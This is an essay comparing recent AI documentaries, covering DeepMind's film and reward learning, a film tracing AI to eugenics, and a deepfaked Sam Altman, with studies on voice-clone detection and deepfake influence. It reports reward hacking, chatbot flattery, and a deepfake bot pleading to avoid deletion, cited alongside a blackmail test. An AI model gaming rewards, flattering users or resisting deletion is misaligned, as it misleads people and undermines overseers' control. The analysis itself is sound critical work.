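The film was Hassabis's idea. Nearly a decade ago he asked Kohs how he would have documented the Manhattan Project, according to *There's a Hit Movie Set Deep Inside an AI Lab* (Cohen, 2026). Kohs had spent ten years at NFL Films and told Cohen his aim is "to make goosebumps". He had also made commercials for Google and an earlier documentary about AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go.

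Google paid for *The Thinking Game* and owns the copyright, as The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026) reports. Kohs and his producer, Gary Krieg, filmed from 2018 to 2024. They could go anywhere in DeepMind's London headquarters, including secure areas that some employees never see, and Kohs often filmed Hassabis alone at home between ten at night and four in the morning. Kohs had much more access to Hassabis than Daniel Roher, who interviewed him for *The AI Doc*.

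That access let the director film scenes no outsider could have, including some of the laboratory's failures. But a director who works for the company he is filming has reasons to portray it favorably. The Express Tribune calls the film "undeniably flattering" and argues that critics who call it advertising "miss the point". The film can be both informative and an advertisement. Nobody seems to have reported whether Google could veto a scene.

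### What 300 million views means

*The Thinking Game* premiered at the Tribeca Festival in June 2024 and had a short run in British cinemas in March 2025. Google released it free on the Google DeepMind YouTube channel on 25 November 2025. Four weeks later Hassabis announced that it had passed 200 million views, according to Benzinga's *Ivanka Trump Congratulates Google DeepMind CEO* (2025). By mid-January it had close to 300 million.

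Chen (2026), in a blog post from 17 February also titled *The Thinking Game*, gives 301,913,693 views and 189,405 likes for the film. So the film gained nearly 100 million views in about three weeks, but only a few million in the following month. It also had roughly one like for every 1,600 views, which is very low for a popular video.

Paid promotion could explain both figures. Tubefilter's *This Blank Video Makes A Point About YouTube View Counts* (2015) describes how an advertising agency spent $1,400 to run four minutes of silent white screen as an ad before other videos and got more than 100,000 views. Nobody has shown that Google promoted *The Thinking Game* this way. YouTube may instead have recommended it to many people over the holidays, and people watching on a television seldom press the like button.

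Since August 2026, YouTube has counted a view as soon as the first frame loads, and Tubefilter's *Are YouTube's viewcounts inflated?* cites an estimate that only six in ten public views now involve real watching. That estimate does not apply to the film's first 300 million views, which were counted under an older rule that required a minimum watch time. But those views could still include people who left long before the end. Google knows how many people finished the film and could publish the number. Even if only one view in a hundred was complete, that would be three million full viewings, nearly thirty times the number of cinema tickets that *The AI Doc* sold in two weeks.

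### What the film teaches about the science

Kohs clearly explains reinforcement learning, a method of training AI in which a program tries actions, gets a reward for some of them, and gradually does more of whatever brought the reward. DeepMind's researchers began with the video game Pong. They gave their program no information about the controls or the rules and only rewarded it for points. Within three months it could beat people. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the program matched human players after 300 games. When the researchers let it continue, it learned to dig a tunnel through the wall and bounce the ball around behind the bricks.

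The Breakout program and the one that steered its boat round a lagoon both found a way to score that their makers had not thought of. The tunnel delighted DeepMind's researchers because they wanted a high score in Breakout, while the boat program's makers wanted something other than a high score. One more sentence of narration could have turned the film's Breakout demonstration into a lesson on alignment, but Video Highlight's *The Thinking Game*, a machine-made outline of the whole film, does not mention anyone making the connection.

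Most of the second half is about AlphaFold, the system for which Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and that shape largely determines what the protein does in the body. Finding one shape by experiment could take months or years. Every two years, researchers compete to predict shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. The organisers treat a score above 90 out of 100 as a solution.

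In its first attempt, in 2018, DeepMind beat the second-placed team by nearly 50 percent, but its predictions were still too poor for biologists to use. Hassabis compares this to having "the tallest ladder when you're going to the moon". He put together a new team with more biological expertise, and in 2020 that team passed the threshold. When he learns that the system could predict the shape of every known protein in about a month, he suggests doing that and giving away the results. Viewers learn that an AI system can win a contest and still be useless, which is worth remembering when a company announces a test score.

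Some specialists object to the claim that DeepMind "solved" protein folding. In an online discussion reproduced by frontpage, a former competitor said DeepMind confuses two problems. AlphaFold predicts a protein's finished shape, but it does not explain how the chain folds into it. He also doubted that perfect predictions would do much to cure diseases, because drug trials mostly fail for other reasons. He objected to the wording but still called the predictions an impressive achievement.

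### Four passages about risk

Risk comes up in four places in Video Highlight's outline of the film. Near the beginning, speakers mention growing concern about AI and an international summit on its safety. After DeepMind's program beats professionals at StarCraft, a war game, they discuss military use, surveillance, and how people could control something smarter than themselves. Between the two protein competitions, they discuss lost jobs, disinformation and what values AGI should have. The film ends with a call for responsible stewardship. About one in seven entries concerns risk. If each entry covers the same amount of time, a rough guess is that risk takes up about 12 of the film's 84 minutes.

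In the third and most alarming passage, a speaker says that every government would hold emergency meetings if an email announced the arrival of a superior alien civilisation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used this comparison for years. Yet the film then shows the laboratory redoubling its work on proteins. The warnings tend to make Hassabis look thoughtful, and his success then seems to justify the confidence.

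Kohs does include structural risk. Deciphr AI's *The Thinking Game*, a set of machine-made notes, quotes one speaker saying that "AGI is coming whether we do it here at Deep Mind or not", and that people therefore need institutions to protect them. Earlier in the film, another speaker says AlphaGo's victory over the world's top-rated player was China's "Sputnik moment" and "launched an AI space race". So a DeepMind project helped start a race that someone at DeepMind later treats as inevitable. An independent director might have put the two remarks side by side and asked Hassabis about them.

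The film also repeats Google's promise to Hassabis about military uses of DeepMind's technology. In February 2025 Google removed from its published AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The removal came after the premiere but nine months before the YouTube release, so the filmmakers had time to add a caption about it.

DeepMind's independence has also shrunk. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), by a writer who works at a Chinese AI laboratory, recounts how Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group after ChatGPT came out. Kohs was still filming then, but neither the outline nor the notes mention the merger. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive but stayed on as chairman, so viewers who find him reassuring in the film are now trusting someone who no longer runs the laboratory. Huxiu reports that the laboratory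 would no longer have a separate chief executive and would be fully absorbed into Google. Koray Kavukcuoglu has since taken it over, according to The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*.

Hassabis has spoken more directly about AI risk elsewhere. In a conversation published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and asked for regulation that can keep up. ChessBase's *Hassabis on chess and AI* (2026) introduced a 15-minute video in which he explains why he worries about AI going rogue.

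### How viewers responded to Hassabis

The discussion on frontpage is a small sample of how audiences respond to a hero. One person called Hassabis "a true superhero" and admired him more than anyone else in technology. Another watched a 25-second scene more than ten times. In it, Hassabis decides to release the protein predictions, and the commenter was moved that he did not seem to consider profit at all. Someone replied that the predictions had little commercial value on their own and that releasing them improved his chances of a Nobel Prize. Others called the film propaganda or a "puff piece".

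One British viewer had been more against DeepMind than for it. The film gave him "reason to think some heart is involved", though he still disliked Google and AGI still frightened him. He came to trust the company more without worrying less about the technology, as one would expect if liking a person carries over to his employer. But these are anonymous comments from a forum for programmers, many of whom already had opinions about DeepMind, so they are little evidence of how other viewers reacted.

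The critic for Next Best Picture was unmoved by Hassabis and asked where "the itch" to create such an algorithm came from, and who had said it was necessary. Kohs answers by portraying Hassabis as a gifted child who loved chess, while Veatch gives a much less flattering answer.

### A history of AI that begins with eugenics

Veatch paid for *Ghost in the Machine* herself and made it largely from Zoom calls, according to anlen and Cizek's *Valerie Veatch Connects AI and Eugenics in 'Ghost in the Machine'*. The film's title comes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used the phrase in 1949 to mock the idea of a mind separate from the body, as POV Magazine's *Ghost in the Machine Review* explains.

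She argues that AI grew out of eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. Kandalaft (2026), in *Ghost in the Machine offers a critical deep dive*, describes a line from the men who set out to quantify human intelligence in the 19th and early 20th centuries to today's technology companies. Adams, in *"Ghost in the Machine" Is a Documentary*, calls these men "a handful of guys obsessed with numbers". Karl Pearson, for example, developed some of the basic tools of modern statistics and ran a eugenics laboratory in London. William Shockley shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor and started one of the first semiconductor companies in what became Silicon Valley. He later claimed that black people were genetically less intelligent, and proposed paying people with low IQ scores to be sterilised.

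The interviewees are mostly computer scientists and social scientists, including Emily Bender, who appears only briefly in Roher's film. Gibson (2026), in *Ghost in the Machine*, describes them connecting AI's roots with eugenics. No account of the film mentions an interview with the head of an AI company. Elon Musk and Sam Altman feature as AI's leading "evangelical supporters", in the words of Screen Anarchy's *GHOST IN THE MACHINE, A Must-See AI Primer* (2026). Viewers see them as examples of a way of thinking and do not get to know them as individuals.

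Most of the harms Veatch names are already happening. Creative Good's *Ghost in the Machine shows what we're fighting against* (2026) lists exploited labour, environmental damage and extreme concentration of power. The New Current's *Ghost in the Machine* (2026) stresses the human exploitation that AI needs to function. In a well-known case, workers in Kenya earned less than two dollars an hour reading descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could train a filter for ChatGPT. Replacing Altman would not have raised their pay, because other companies bought the same kind of work from similar contractors.

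### Whether the history explains the harm

The history is real, but it doesn't support the whole argument. Doctors use Pearson's statistics to test vaccines, and his beliefs don't make the vaccines dangerous. Neural networks also have other origins. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts proposed a mathematical model of a nerve cell because they wanted to understand the brain. The eugenics connection more persuasively explains the assumption that intelligence is a single quantity that some people, or machines, have more of. Companies rely on something like this assumption when they promise a machine that will exceed humans at everything.

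*Ghost in the Machine* explains much less about alignment. A program rewarded for the wrong thing will pursue the wrong thing whatever its makers believe about race. Creative Good welcomed the film as a corrective to news coverage that asks only whether AI will kill everyone, and found it laughable to say that the same technology might destroy humanity and cure cancer. Both could be true, because a system able to design a medicine might also be able to design a poison. Someone who learned about AI only from this film could end up understanding who is harmed by AI today but dismissing the danger that worries Hinton and Bengio.

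Reviewers mostly liked *Ghost in the Machine*. Rotten Tomatoes counted 79 percent of 14 reviews as positive, according to *Ghost in the Machine (2026 film)*, and TheWrap's *'Ghost in the Machine' Review* called it a "radical, necessary Molotov cocktail". Several had doubts about how Veatch handles the past. Geek Vibes Nation found the early history "incredibly rushed" and thought it could have filled the whole film. In Review Online (2026) wrote that "sloppy craft" undermined valuable historical work, and that the case for resisting AI was weak coming from a director who had used it herself. InSession Film titled its review *'Ghost in the Machine' is Already Behind the Times*. The rushing is a more serious problem than Veatch's use of AI, which does not make her history wrong. A claim that spans 150 years needs its intermediate steps, and viewers new to the subject cannot supply them.

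### Reach and explanation

| | *The Thinking Game* | *Ghost in the Machine* |
|---|---|---|
| Central figure | Demis Hassabis | None |
| Explanation of technology | How programs learn from rewards, and how AlphaFold came to predict protein shapes | Where the ideas behind AI came from |
| Kinds of risk shown | Military misuse, surveillance, loss of control, lost jobs | Exploited labour, discrimination, pollution, concentrated power |
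| Causes named | Speed, international rivalry, weak global coordination | Eugenics, racism, profit, hype |
| Remedy implied | Careful leaders and new international institutions | Resistance to AI products and to the claims made for them |
| Audience reached | About 302 million YouTube views by February 2026 | No public total |

*Ghost in the Machine* premiered on television on 14 September 2026 in the *Independent Lens* series, according to PBS. It is also free on a PBS YouTube channel, and the film's website has an invitation to host screenings. The documentary's audience is almost certainly far smaller than Google's audience for *The Thinking Game*.

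It may be partly true that a hero attracts viewers and a structural explanation drives them away, since the story of a gifted boy who grows up to win a Nobel Prize is more pleasant to watch than an account of the sterilisation of almost 400,000 people in Nazi Germany. But the two films differ in almost everything else as well. One of the world's richest companies paid for *The Thinking Game* and owns the website where people watched it, while Veatch made *Ghost in the Machine* with her own money and used Zoom.

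The release history of *The Thinking Game* is evidence that Hassabis's likeability doesn't fully explain the film's popularity. The film went to festivals in June 2024 and reached British cinemas in March 2025, but it became a hit only when Google made it free on YouTube.

Kohs could also have kept his hero and covered the structural causes. He filmed Hassabis explaining that he sold DeepMind to Google against his investors' wishes, largely to get the computing power he needed. That is a clear, personal introduction to why AI research ends up inside huge companies. A few more minutes on what Google wanted in return, and on the 2023 merger, would have fitted the same story. Google's ownership of the film is at least as good an explanation for these omissions as the choice of a hero.

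A fair test would need two versions of one documentary with the same facts, length and publicity, only one of which follows a founder. Researchers could randomly assign viewers to a version, record how many finish it, and then ask them why an AI system might cause harm.

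## Deepfaking Sam Altman and the use of simulated voices

Daniel Roher persuaded Altman to sit down for *The AI Doc*, but Adam Bhala Lough could not get an interview for his own documentary, *Deepfaking Sam Altman*. Lough, who co-directed the HBO series *Telemarketers*, had Altman's personal phone number and had promised studios an interview, but Altman never answered his calls, texts or emails. When Lough turned up at OpenAI's San Francisco offices with a crew, he had to leave. He then commissioned a simulated person, an AI-generated likeness of Altman that answers as if it were him, and interviewed that instead. The film premiered at the South by Southwest festival in March 2025 and opened in New York on 16 January 2026.

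### Building Sam Bot

No American company would deepfake Altman for Lough. Gralla, in *Film Review*, attributes this to fear of Altman's power, though he says nobody gave Lough a reason. A general fear of lawsuits would explain it equally well. Lough went to India and hired Devi Singh Jadoun, a deepfake artist known for turning Bollywood stars into Barbies, according to Homegrown's *In 'Deepfaking Sam Altman', Devi Singh Jadoun Builds An Uncanny Valley*. They searched the internet for every recording and image of Altman. Film Obsessive's *SXSW 2025 Deepfaking Sam Altman* (2025) describes a plan to load a chatbot with Altman's public interviews, seat an actor opposite Lough, and put Altman's face over the actor's.

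Lough told anlen and Cizek, in *The Synthesis*, that he wanted Sam Bot, as he called the deepfake, to have a face almost nobody could tell from Altman's, but that the result was closer to a video game character. He thought the language model and the voice were "fantastic". Liedtke also thought the bot captured Altman's contemplative manner and almost soothing way of talking, but The A.V. Club's *Nothing says "giving up"* called the voice "merely passable". The review also describes the bot getting basic maths wrong and speculating that a former mayor of San Francisco was secretly transgender.

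Nolan (2026) reports in *A filmmaker deepfaked Sam Altman for his movie about AI* that Lough also used ChatGPT to write a script for the actor. So some of the deepfaked Altman's words seem to have come from OpenAI's own product, and a viewer would have trouble telling which ones.

On camera, lawyers warn Lough that putting a fake Altman in a commercial film could violate Altman's right of publicity, the right to control commercial uses of one's name, face and voice. They say it would be safer to delete the bot and everything used to make it. Lough told Liedtke he was "as close to bulletproof as possible". His reasons, which he gave to anlen and Cizek, were that the film was partly a parody, that Altman was a public figure who had ignored his requests, and that Lough had never tried to fool anyone. But he admitted the film was not a total parody, because he had hoped to get "some real answers"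 from the bot. His producers still worried about keeping it, and he eventually handed it over to Altman through the technology journalist Kara Swisher. Lough doesn't know what happened to it after that.

### A friend on an iPad

Lough told Nolan that he learned little or nothing about Altman from the process, but a lot about the technology. He was most surprised by how attached he became. He told anlen and Cizek that he had "gained a friend", which he did not think the real Altman would have given him. In *An Interview with (the Real) Adam Bhala Lough* (Pearlman, 2026), he compares watching the bot improve to watching his children grow. When Swisher told him the bot was just code on an iPad, he answered with a scene about the death of his son's hamster, which had been more than a rodent to the boy.

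Lough also told Pearlman that Devi had put an instruction in the bot's code to be friendly to him. This instruction explains much of the friendship, but Lough became attached even though he knew about it. People who use commercial chatbots are in a similar position, except that they seldom see the instructions.

Chatbots can also learn to flatter users without anyone intending it. In April 2025, a month after the film's premiere, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively agreeable, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. People tend to approve of flattery, so a model rewarded for approval learns to flatter, just as the boat-racing program learned to circle its lagoon.

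When Lough considered deleting Sam Bot, it generated pleas for its survival, including "I am not just a tool" and a question about whether his lawyers would argue for its right to exist. Lough believes it was manipulating him because it wanted to stay alive, and Liedtke likewise presents the scene as showing the technology's "penchant for manipulation and self-preservation".

A simpler explanation is that language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, including many stories about machines that beg for their lives. Once someone tells a model that they may delete it, a plea is a likely continuation. Such behaviour could still be harmful, because a program that imitates a desire to survive could act on it if it had access to other software. Anthropic published the set-up of its blackmail test and counted the results over many runs, whereas Lough's audience sees only the exchanges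 he chose, which are much weaker evidence of how such systems behave.

### How much of the film is staged

Lough told anlen and Cizek that he documented changes of plan, including mistakes, in real time. Seitz (2026) doubts this in *Deepfaking Sam Altman AI Film Review*. He says parts of the film seem "scripted and acted to some degree" and calls it a hybrid of fiction and nonfiction. His best argument is that Lough, an experienced director with experienced colleagues, must have foreseen the legal problem, and that the lawyers presumably signed releases before they warned him on camera. That makes Lough's later anguish over whether to delete the bot look contrived.

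The A.V. Club also uses the word "staged" for a conversation in which Lough, out of ideas, decides to let Sam Bot direct. The bot suggests shots such as "a duck using a laptop", and the crew tries to film them. Lough told Pearlman he had expected the bot to do a terrible job and wanted the film to be as funny as possible, so he set up at least this failure knowing roughly how it would turn out.

None of this proves that Lough invented his affection for the bot. He has described it consistently in interviews, even telling Nolan it probably meant he was gullible and naive. But a viewer can't tell how much of the attachment came from talking to the software and how much from needing an ending for the film. His young son's reaction may be more useful evidence. Seitz thought the boy had the healthier attitude, treating Sam Bot as a faulty toy that got caught pretending to know things.

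### How a simulated person works

A simulated person usually has three parts, each of which a different company may have made.

The first is a language model, which writes the replies. It can already write English, so the builder only has to make it sound like a particular person. He can describe the person in standing instructions, have the software look up relevant passages from the person's interviews for each question, or train the model further on the person's writing. Lough said only that they were "inputting" Altman's blog posts and interviews, which could mean any of these.

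The second part is a voice clone, computer-generated speech made to sound like a particular person. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) explains the usual method. One neural network, the encoder, converts recordings of the voice into a compact list of numbers that represents its characteristics. Another, the decoder, combines that list with new text to produce speech. The decoder doesn't need a recording of Altman saying the words, so it can produce any text in his voice. Voice cloning is also cheap. Barrington, Cooper and Farid note in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025) that the man who made the fake Biden call earned $150 for it, using a service that offered instant cloning from $5 a month.

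The face is added last. In a face swap, an actor supplies the expressions and head movements, and software redraws each frame with the other person's features. Newer programs can generate the whole moving figure without an actor. For an experiment in 2024, psychologists at the University of Bristol made such a figure from a single three-minute video.

Suppose Lough asks the finished bot whether Altman would let an AI take over his job. The software combines the question with the builder's instructions, including the one about being friendly, and perhaps some passages from Altman's interviews. The model then calculates how likely each possible next word is. After "I'd be", a model supplied with Altman's blog posts might give "excited" a probability of 30 percent and "horrified" less than 1 percent. It picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The reply might be, "I'd be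 excited to see that. If an AI could run OpenAI better than I can, it should." The voice clone then reads this out in Altman's unhurried way.

This invented reply happens to be close to something Altman really said. Liedtke reports that Altman told Forbes an AI model could eventually replace him, and that he "would never stand in the way of that". But the bot's reply isn't evidence of what Altman thinks, because it doesn't depend on his private views. If he secretly dreaded being replaced and had never told anyone, his blog posts and interviews would be the same, and so would the reply. At best, it summarises what he has already said in public. Changing the builder's instructions could easily change the reply without any change in Altman's opinion.

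The problem is worse when the model has no public record to summarise. If Lough asked what Altman told his directors in the week before they dismissed him, the model would probably produce an equally fluent answer, and the voice would sound just as confident.

Even if the real Altman is insincere in an interview, people can compare his answer with his later conduct and accuse him of breaking his word. They can't do this with Sam Bot's answers, because no person gave them. In *Songs of Theatre and Robots*, the theatre director Teodorescu describes synthetic voices as separating the speaker, to whom an audience attributes lines and intentions, from any actual person. Lough's audience hears a speaker of this kind, called Sam.

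### The "Sky" voice and Scarlett Johansson

Lough told Nolan that he had thought about deepfaking Altman for some time, but that a dispute in May 2024 "gave me license to do it". OpenAI had demonstrated a new version of ChatGPT that could hold a spoken conversation. One of its voices, Sky, reminded many people of Scarlett Johansson, who plays an AI system in the 2013 film *Her*. Altman posted the single word "her" on the day of the demonstration. Johansson then said publicly that he had asked her to voice ChatGPT the previous September and that she had declined. She said he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration, but OpenAI went ahead before they could talk. Her lawyers asked the company how it had made the voice.

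OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT's Sky voice but denied copying Scarlett Johansson. It said another professional actress had recorded Sky in her natural voice, and that it had cast this actress before Altman approached Johansson. The Washington Post examined documents and recordings that supported this account. NPR asked researchers at Arizona State University to compare Sky with the voices of about 600 actresses. Their software rated Johansson's voice as more similar to Sky than 98 percent of the others, but it often rated Anne Hathaway's and Keri Russell's as more similar than hers.

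Lough told anlen and Cizek that Altman "stole" Johansson's voice. If he meant that OpenAI had cloned it, the evidence is against him. Johansson's complaint that the voice resembled hers is harder to dismiss, and Altman's one-word post made it more credible. Hiring a different performer isn't always a defence in American law. In 1988 a federal appeals court ruled in favour of Bette Midler after she turned down Ford's advertising agency and it got one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a commercial.

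Sky was at most an imitation by a consenting actress, while Lough cloned Altman's actual voice without asking his permission. "He did this to her, so I'm going to do it to him" works as a joke and may explain why Altman would have looked foolish suing, but it is a weak legal argument because any wrong was done to Johansson, not Lough. Parody and American law's protection of commentary on public figures are better arguments.

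### Anthony Bourdain's voice in Roadrunner

In 2021 Morgan Neville released *Roadrunner*, a documentary about the chef and television presenter Anthony Bourdain, who had killed himself three years earlier. In one scene, his friend David Choe, an artist, begins reading aloud an email from Bourdain. Bourdain's voice takes over and asks whether Choe is happy. A writer for The New Yorker asked Neville how he had obtained a recording of a private email. He told her that he had given about a dozen hours of Bourdain's speech to a software company, which generated that line and two others. He said viewers probably couldn't tell which the others were, and he did not identify them.

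Neville said he had checked with Bourdain's widow and literary executor, and that they thought Bourdain would have been fine with it. Ottavia Busia, who had separated from Bourdain before his death, replied publicly that she was certainly not the one who had said so.

Neville's defence was that Bourdain had written every word, which does distinguish his film from *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, in which a program made up the words. But Bourdain could have meant the question to Choe wearily, tenderly or as a joke, and the software had to produce one way of saying it. An audience that knows how he died will listen for despair in a delivery that is a machine's guess. Neville's audience also had no way of knowing the voice was fake until he gave an interview, whereas Lough's audience knows from the title.

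### Whether listeners can tell

Neville was probably right that viewers couldn't pick out the other lines, and cloning has improved a lot since. For *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) cloned the voices of 40 speakers from about four minutes of speech each, then played the clones and real recordings of the same speakers to 50 British listeners. Listeners called the clones human 58 percent of the time and the real voices 62 percent. In a second experiment with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70 and 72 percent. Both gaps could easily be chance. Lavan said in Queen Mary University of London's *AI generated voices now indistinguishable from real human voices* that making the clones had taken "minimal expertise" and "almost no money".

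The researchers also found that listeners recognised 62 percent of real recordings as human when these were mixed with voice clones, but 81 percent when the same recordings were mixed with cruder, generic computer voices. Good fakes seem to make people doubt genuine speech, which could help anyone who wants to disown an embarrassing recording.

Barrington and colleagues used 220 speakers and 604 listeners, divided between two tasks. In one, listeners heard two clips and decided whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker, they said yes about 80 percent of the time. They rarely said yes to two different people with similar voices, so they weren't just answering yes to every pair. In the other task, listeners correctly identified 60.8 percent of clones and 67.4 percent of real voices, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

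| Experiment | Listeners | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues, first test of clones | 50 | Called 58% of clones and 62% of real voices human |
| Lavan and colleagues, second test | 50 | Called 70% of clones and 72% of real voices human |
| Barrington and colleagues, real or AI | 300 | Identified 60.8% of clones and 67.4% of real voices correctly |
| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | Classified 54% of voices and 65% of faces correctly |

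*Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reused recordings made by Lavan's team. Participants were only slightly better than chance at telling AI-generated voices from real ones, and their confidence did not predict whether they were right. They did better with faces. This matches Lough's experience with a deepfake that had a good voice but a poor face, though the faces in the experiment were still photographs.

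Accuracy varies widely in other studies. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reports that many find accuracy between 60 and 80 percent. It also cites an experiment in which participants heard the cloned voice of a professor they knew. They correctly recognised the clone in only 37 percent of cases, so knowing Altman's voice may not help a viewer detect a clone of it. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reports 37.5 percent accuracy on recordings of scam calls, but it tested only 22 people.

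Most of these listeners heard only a sentence or two from strangers. Barrington and colleagues found that people did better with longer clips and unscripted speech, so a long conversation with Sam Bot should be easier to identify as fake than Bourdain's three lines. But people in experiments know that some of the voices are fake, while someone watching an ordinary documentary has no reason to suspect one. Lavan's team tested its listeners in October 2024, so its clones are at least that old, and the results probably understate what current software can do.

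### What film-makers have to disclose

Viewers who can't tell a simulated voice from a real one depend on film-makers to say when a voice is simulated. The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, a duty scheduled to apply from August 2026. For evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works, film-makers need only disclose that the work contains such material, in a way that does not spoil it. The Act defines a deepfake as something that would falsely appear authentic, so Sam Bot's voice might count but its cartoonish face might not.

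No general federal rule in the United States would have required either director to label a cloned voice. Since 2025, California has let the heirs of dead performers and other well-known people sue over unauthorised digital copies. Its law exempts documentaries, unless the film-maker intends to create, and does create, the false impression of an authentic recording. If *Roadrunner* were made in California today, it might well not qualify for that exemption. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA has negotiated rules on consent and payment for digital replicas, as Nolan notes, but those rules cover actors' work and don't protect the subjects of documentaries.

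Documentary-makers also have voluntary guidelines, published in September 2024 by the Archival Producers Alliance, whose members find and license historical footage. The Alliance asks film-makers to tell audiences when material is AI-generated, to keep records of how they made it, and to take special care, including over consent, when simulating real people. Lough favours a small label where viewers might feel manipulated, but told anlen and Cizek that a film as obviously artificial as his didn't need one.

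### A demonstration or a false memory

The case for simulated people in documentaries is that they show a danger instead of describing it. In *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, Lough became attached to a chatbot that he had commissioned and knew to be fake. The New York Times critic Ben Kenigsberg, quoted on the film's Rotten Tomatoes page, said it illustrates both the deficiencies of generative AI and the dangers of investing in it emotionally. Gralla called the film a warning, reasoning that the technology must be insidious if someone as sharp as Lough struggled to decide whether the bot was sentient.

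The film, though, demonstrates only impersonation, flattery and attachment. It cannot show whether OpenAI's systems are safe, and Gralla says it barely touches on subjects such as job losses and authoritarian uses of AI. It may even reassure people about impersonation. Lough filmed in 2024, and Abrahams (2026), in *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, thought the fake was no longer impressive enough to shock anyone. Viewers who laugh at the rubbery face may conclude that deepfakes are easy to spot, although the listening experiments suggest that the voice alone would fool many people.

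The case against simulating Altman's voice is that viewers may later remember the bot's words as his, or let them influence their opinion of him, even if they knew at the time that he never said them. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested a similar effect. In their first two experiments, people watched a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Among viewers who first read a warning that the video was a deepfake, 53, 47 and 56 percent in the three experiments still judged the person guilty because of what the video showed. Without a warning, the figure was about 87 percent in the two experiments that measured it. About half of the people who said they believed the video was fake still relied on it.

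So a label helps a good deal, but a large effect remains. The real effect may be smaller, because the people and events were fictional and some participants may have treated the confession as part of a story they were asked to judge. Two of the three warned groups also had 50 people or fewer. Still, other research has found similar results for real people. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (2025), a review of earlier studies, cites an experiment in which a deepfake worsened viewers' attitudes to the politician it showed even though they did not find it credible.

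A more specific worry is that deepfakes plant false memories, but the evidence that they are especially good at this is weak. *Face/Off* (2023) tested memories of film remakes that never existed. Participants readily "remembered" the remakes, but deepfake clips were no more effective than written descriptions. If that holds for interviews, Sam Bot is no more likely to plant false memories than an actor's invented line in *Artificial* or a made-up quotation in a magazine. Nobody seems to have tested what Lough's viewers remember.

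On balance, Lough's use of a simulation is easier to defend than Neville's, because he told his audience what it was and the bot made such obvious mistakes. Its nonsense is unlikely to mislead anyone about Altman. The plausible replies are more of a problem, since a viewer could easily believe them and has no reason to check. Everyone who buys a ticket can tell from the title that Altman is simulated, but someone who sees a twenty-second clip on a phone may get only his voice, saying something he might have said. A caption shown whenever the bot is talking would also appear in the clip, and would detract very little from the film.

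## What experiments and surveys show about films and beliefs about AI

Critics, campaigners and anonymous commenters have supplied almost all the evidence so far about how audiences respond to the new films about AI leaders. Psychologists and political scientists have more systematic evidence, but it concerns older films, headlines and articles. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to see different films or texts, so the groups start out alike and later differences between them probably come from what they saw. In a survey, people report what they watch and what they think, and researchers have to work out why the two are related.

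### Films and fiction before 2025

In the mid-2010s, Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, tested a full-length film on 56 students, most of them women. Twenty-nine saw *Robot and Frank* (2012), about an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory who befriends the robot that looks after him. The other 27 saw *Safety Not Guaranteed*, from the same summer, about journalists who interview a time-machine inventor. The two groups scored 5.18 and 5.21 on a seven-point scale of transportation, or absorption in the story. Because the films were about equally absorbing, any later difference between the groups probably came from the robot.

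Students who had seen the robot film said they had a much clearer idea of what robots could do for elderly people. They scored one point higher on a five-point scale, and about 16 days later the gap was still 0.97 points. But they were not measurably more willing to use such a robot. The gap in willingness was 0.16 points straight after the film and 0.12 two weeks later, and chance could easily account for either.

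Appel and colleagues put more weight on an indirect route. Students with a clearer idea of robots tended to feel that robots fitted their own principles, and students who felt this were more willing to use one. This evidence is weaker because the researchers randomised only the film, so a student who already liked gadgets might have scored high on all three measures whatever she watched. However, the experiment was so small that it could reliably detect only large effects, of about three-quarters of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's scores vary) or more, so it may have missed a modest effect on willingness.

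The students' lasting "clear idea" of robots was not necessarily accurate. They rated their own clarity, and nobody checked whether their ideas were right. After watching a robot cook and clean, a student could feel clear just from being able to name some chores for it. Marta, the hypothetical dental nurse, also came away from her film with a clear idea of why AI is dangerous, and it was wrong. The researchers expected that a story presenting new technology as a dangerous result of human hubris might produce more negative attitudes, and *Artificial* is much closer to that description than *Robot and Frank*.

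In 2013, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter used YouGov to survey 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots". Young and Carpenter wrote in Good Authority that many people assumed such images from popular culture affected the debate, but hardly anyone had tested this.

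They varied the wording of their questions and whether people first thought about science fiction. Neither change made a significant difference by itself, according to *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction's social impact. Carpenter wrote elsewhere that support for a ban campaign was the same whether or not its name included the words "killer robots". In her view, the weapons themselves frighten people, and the label doesn't add to that fear.

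People who had watched a lot of science fiction over the years were more opposed to autonomous weapons, especially if the survey had first reminded them of the genre. Viewers of dystopian series such as *The Terminator* were more opposed than viewers of *Star Trek*. Young and Carpenter could not control what people had watched over the years, so this part of their work is a correlation. If viewers apply an old film to a policy question mainly when reminded of it, a news story could trigger the film's effect years after they saw it.

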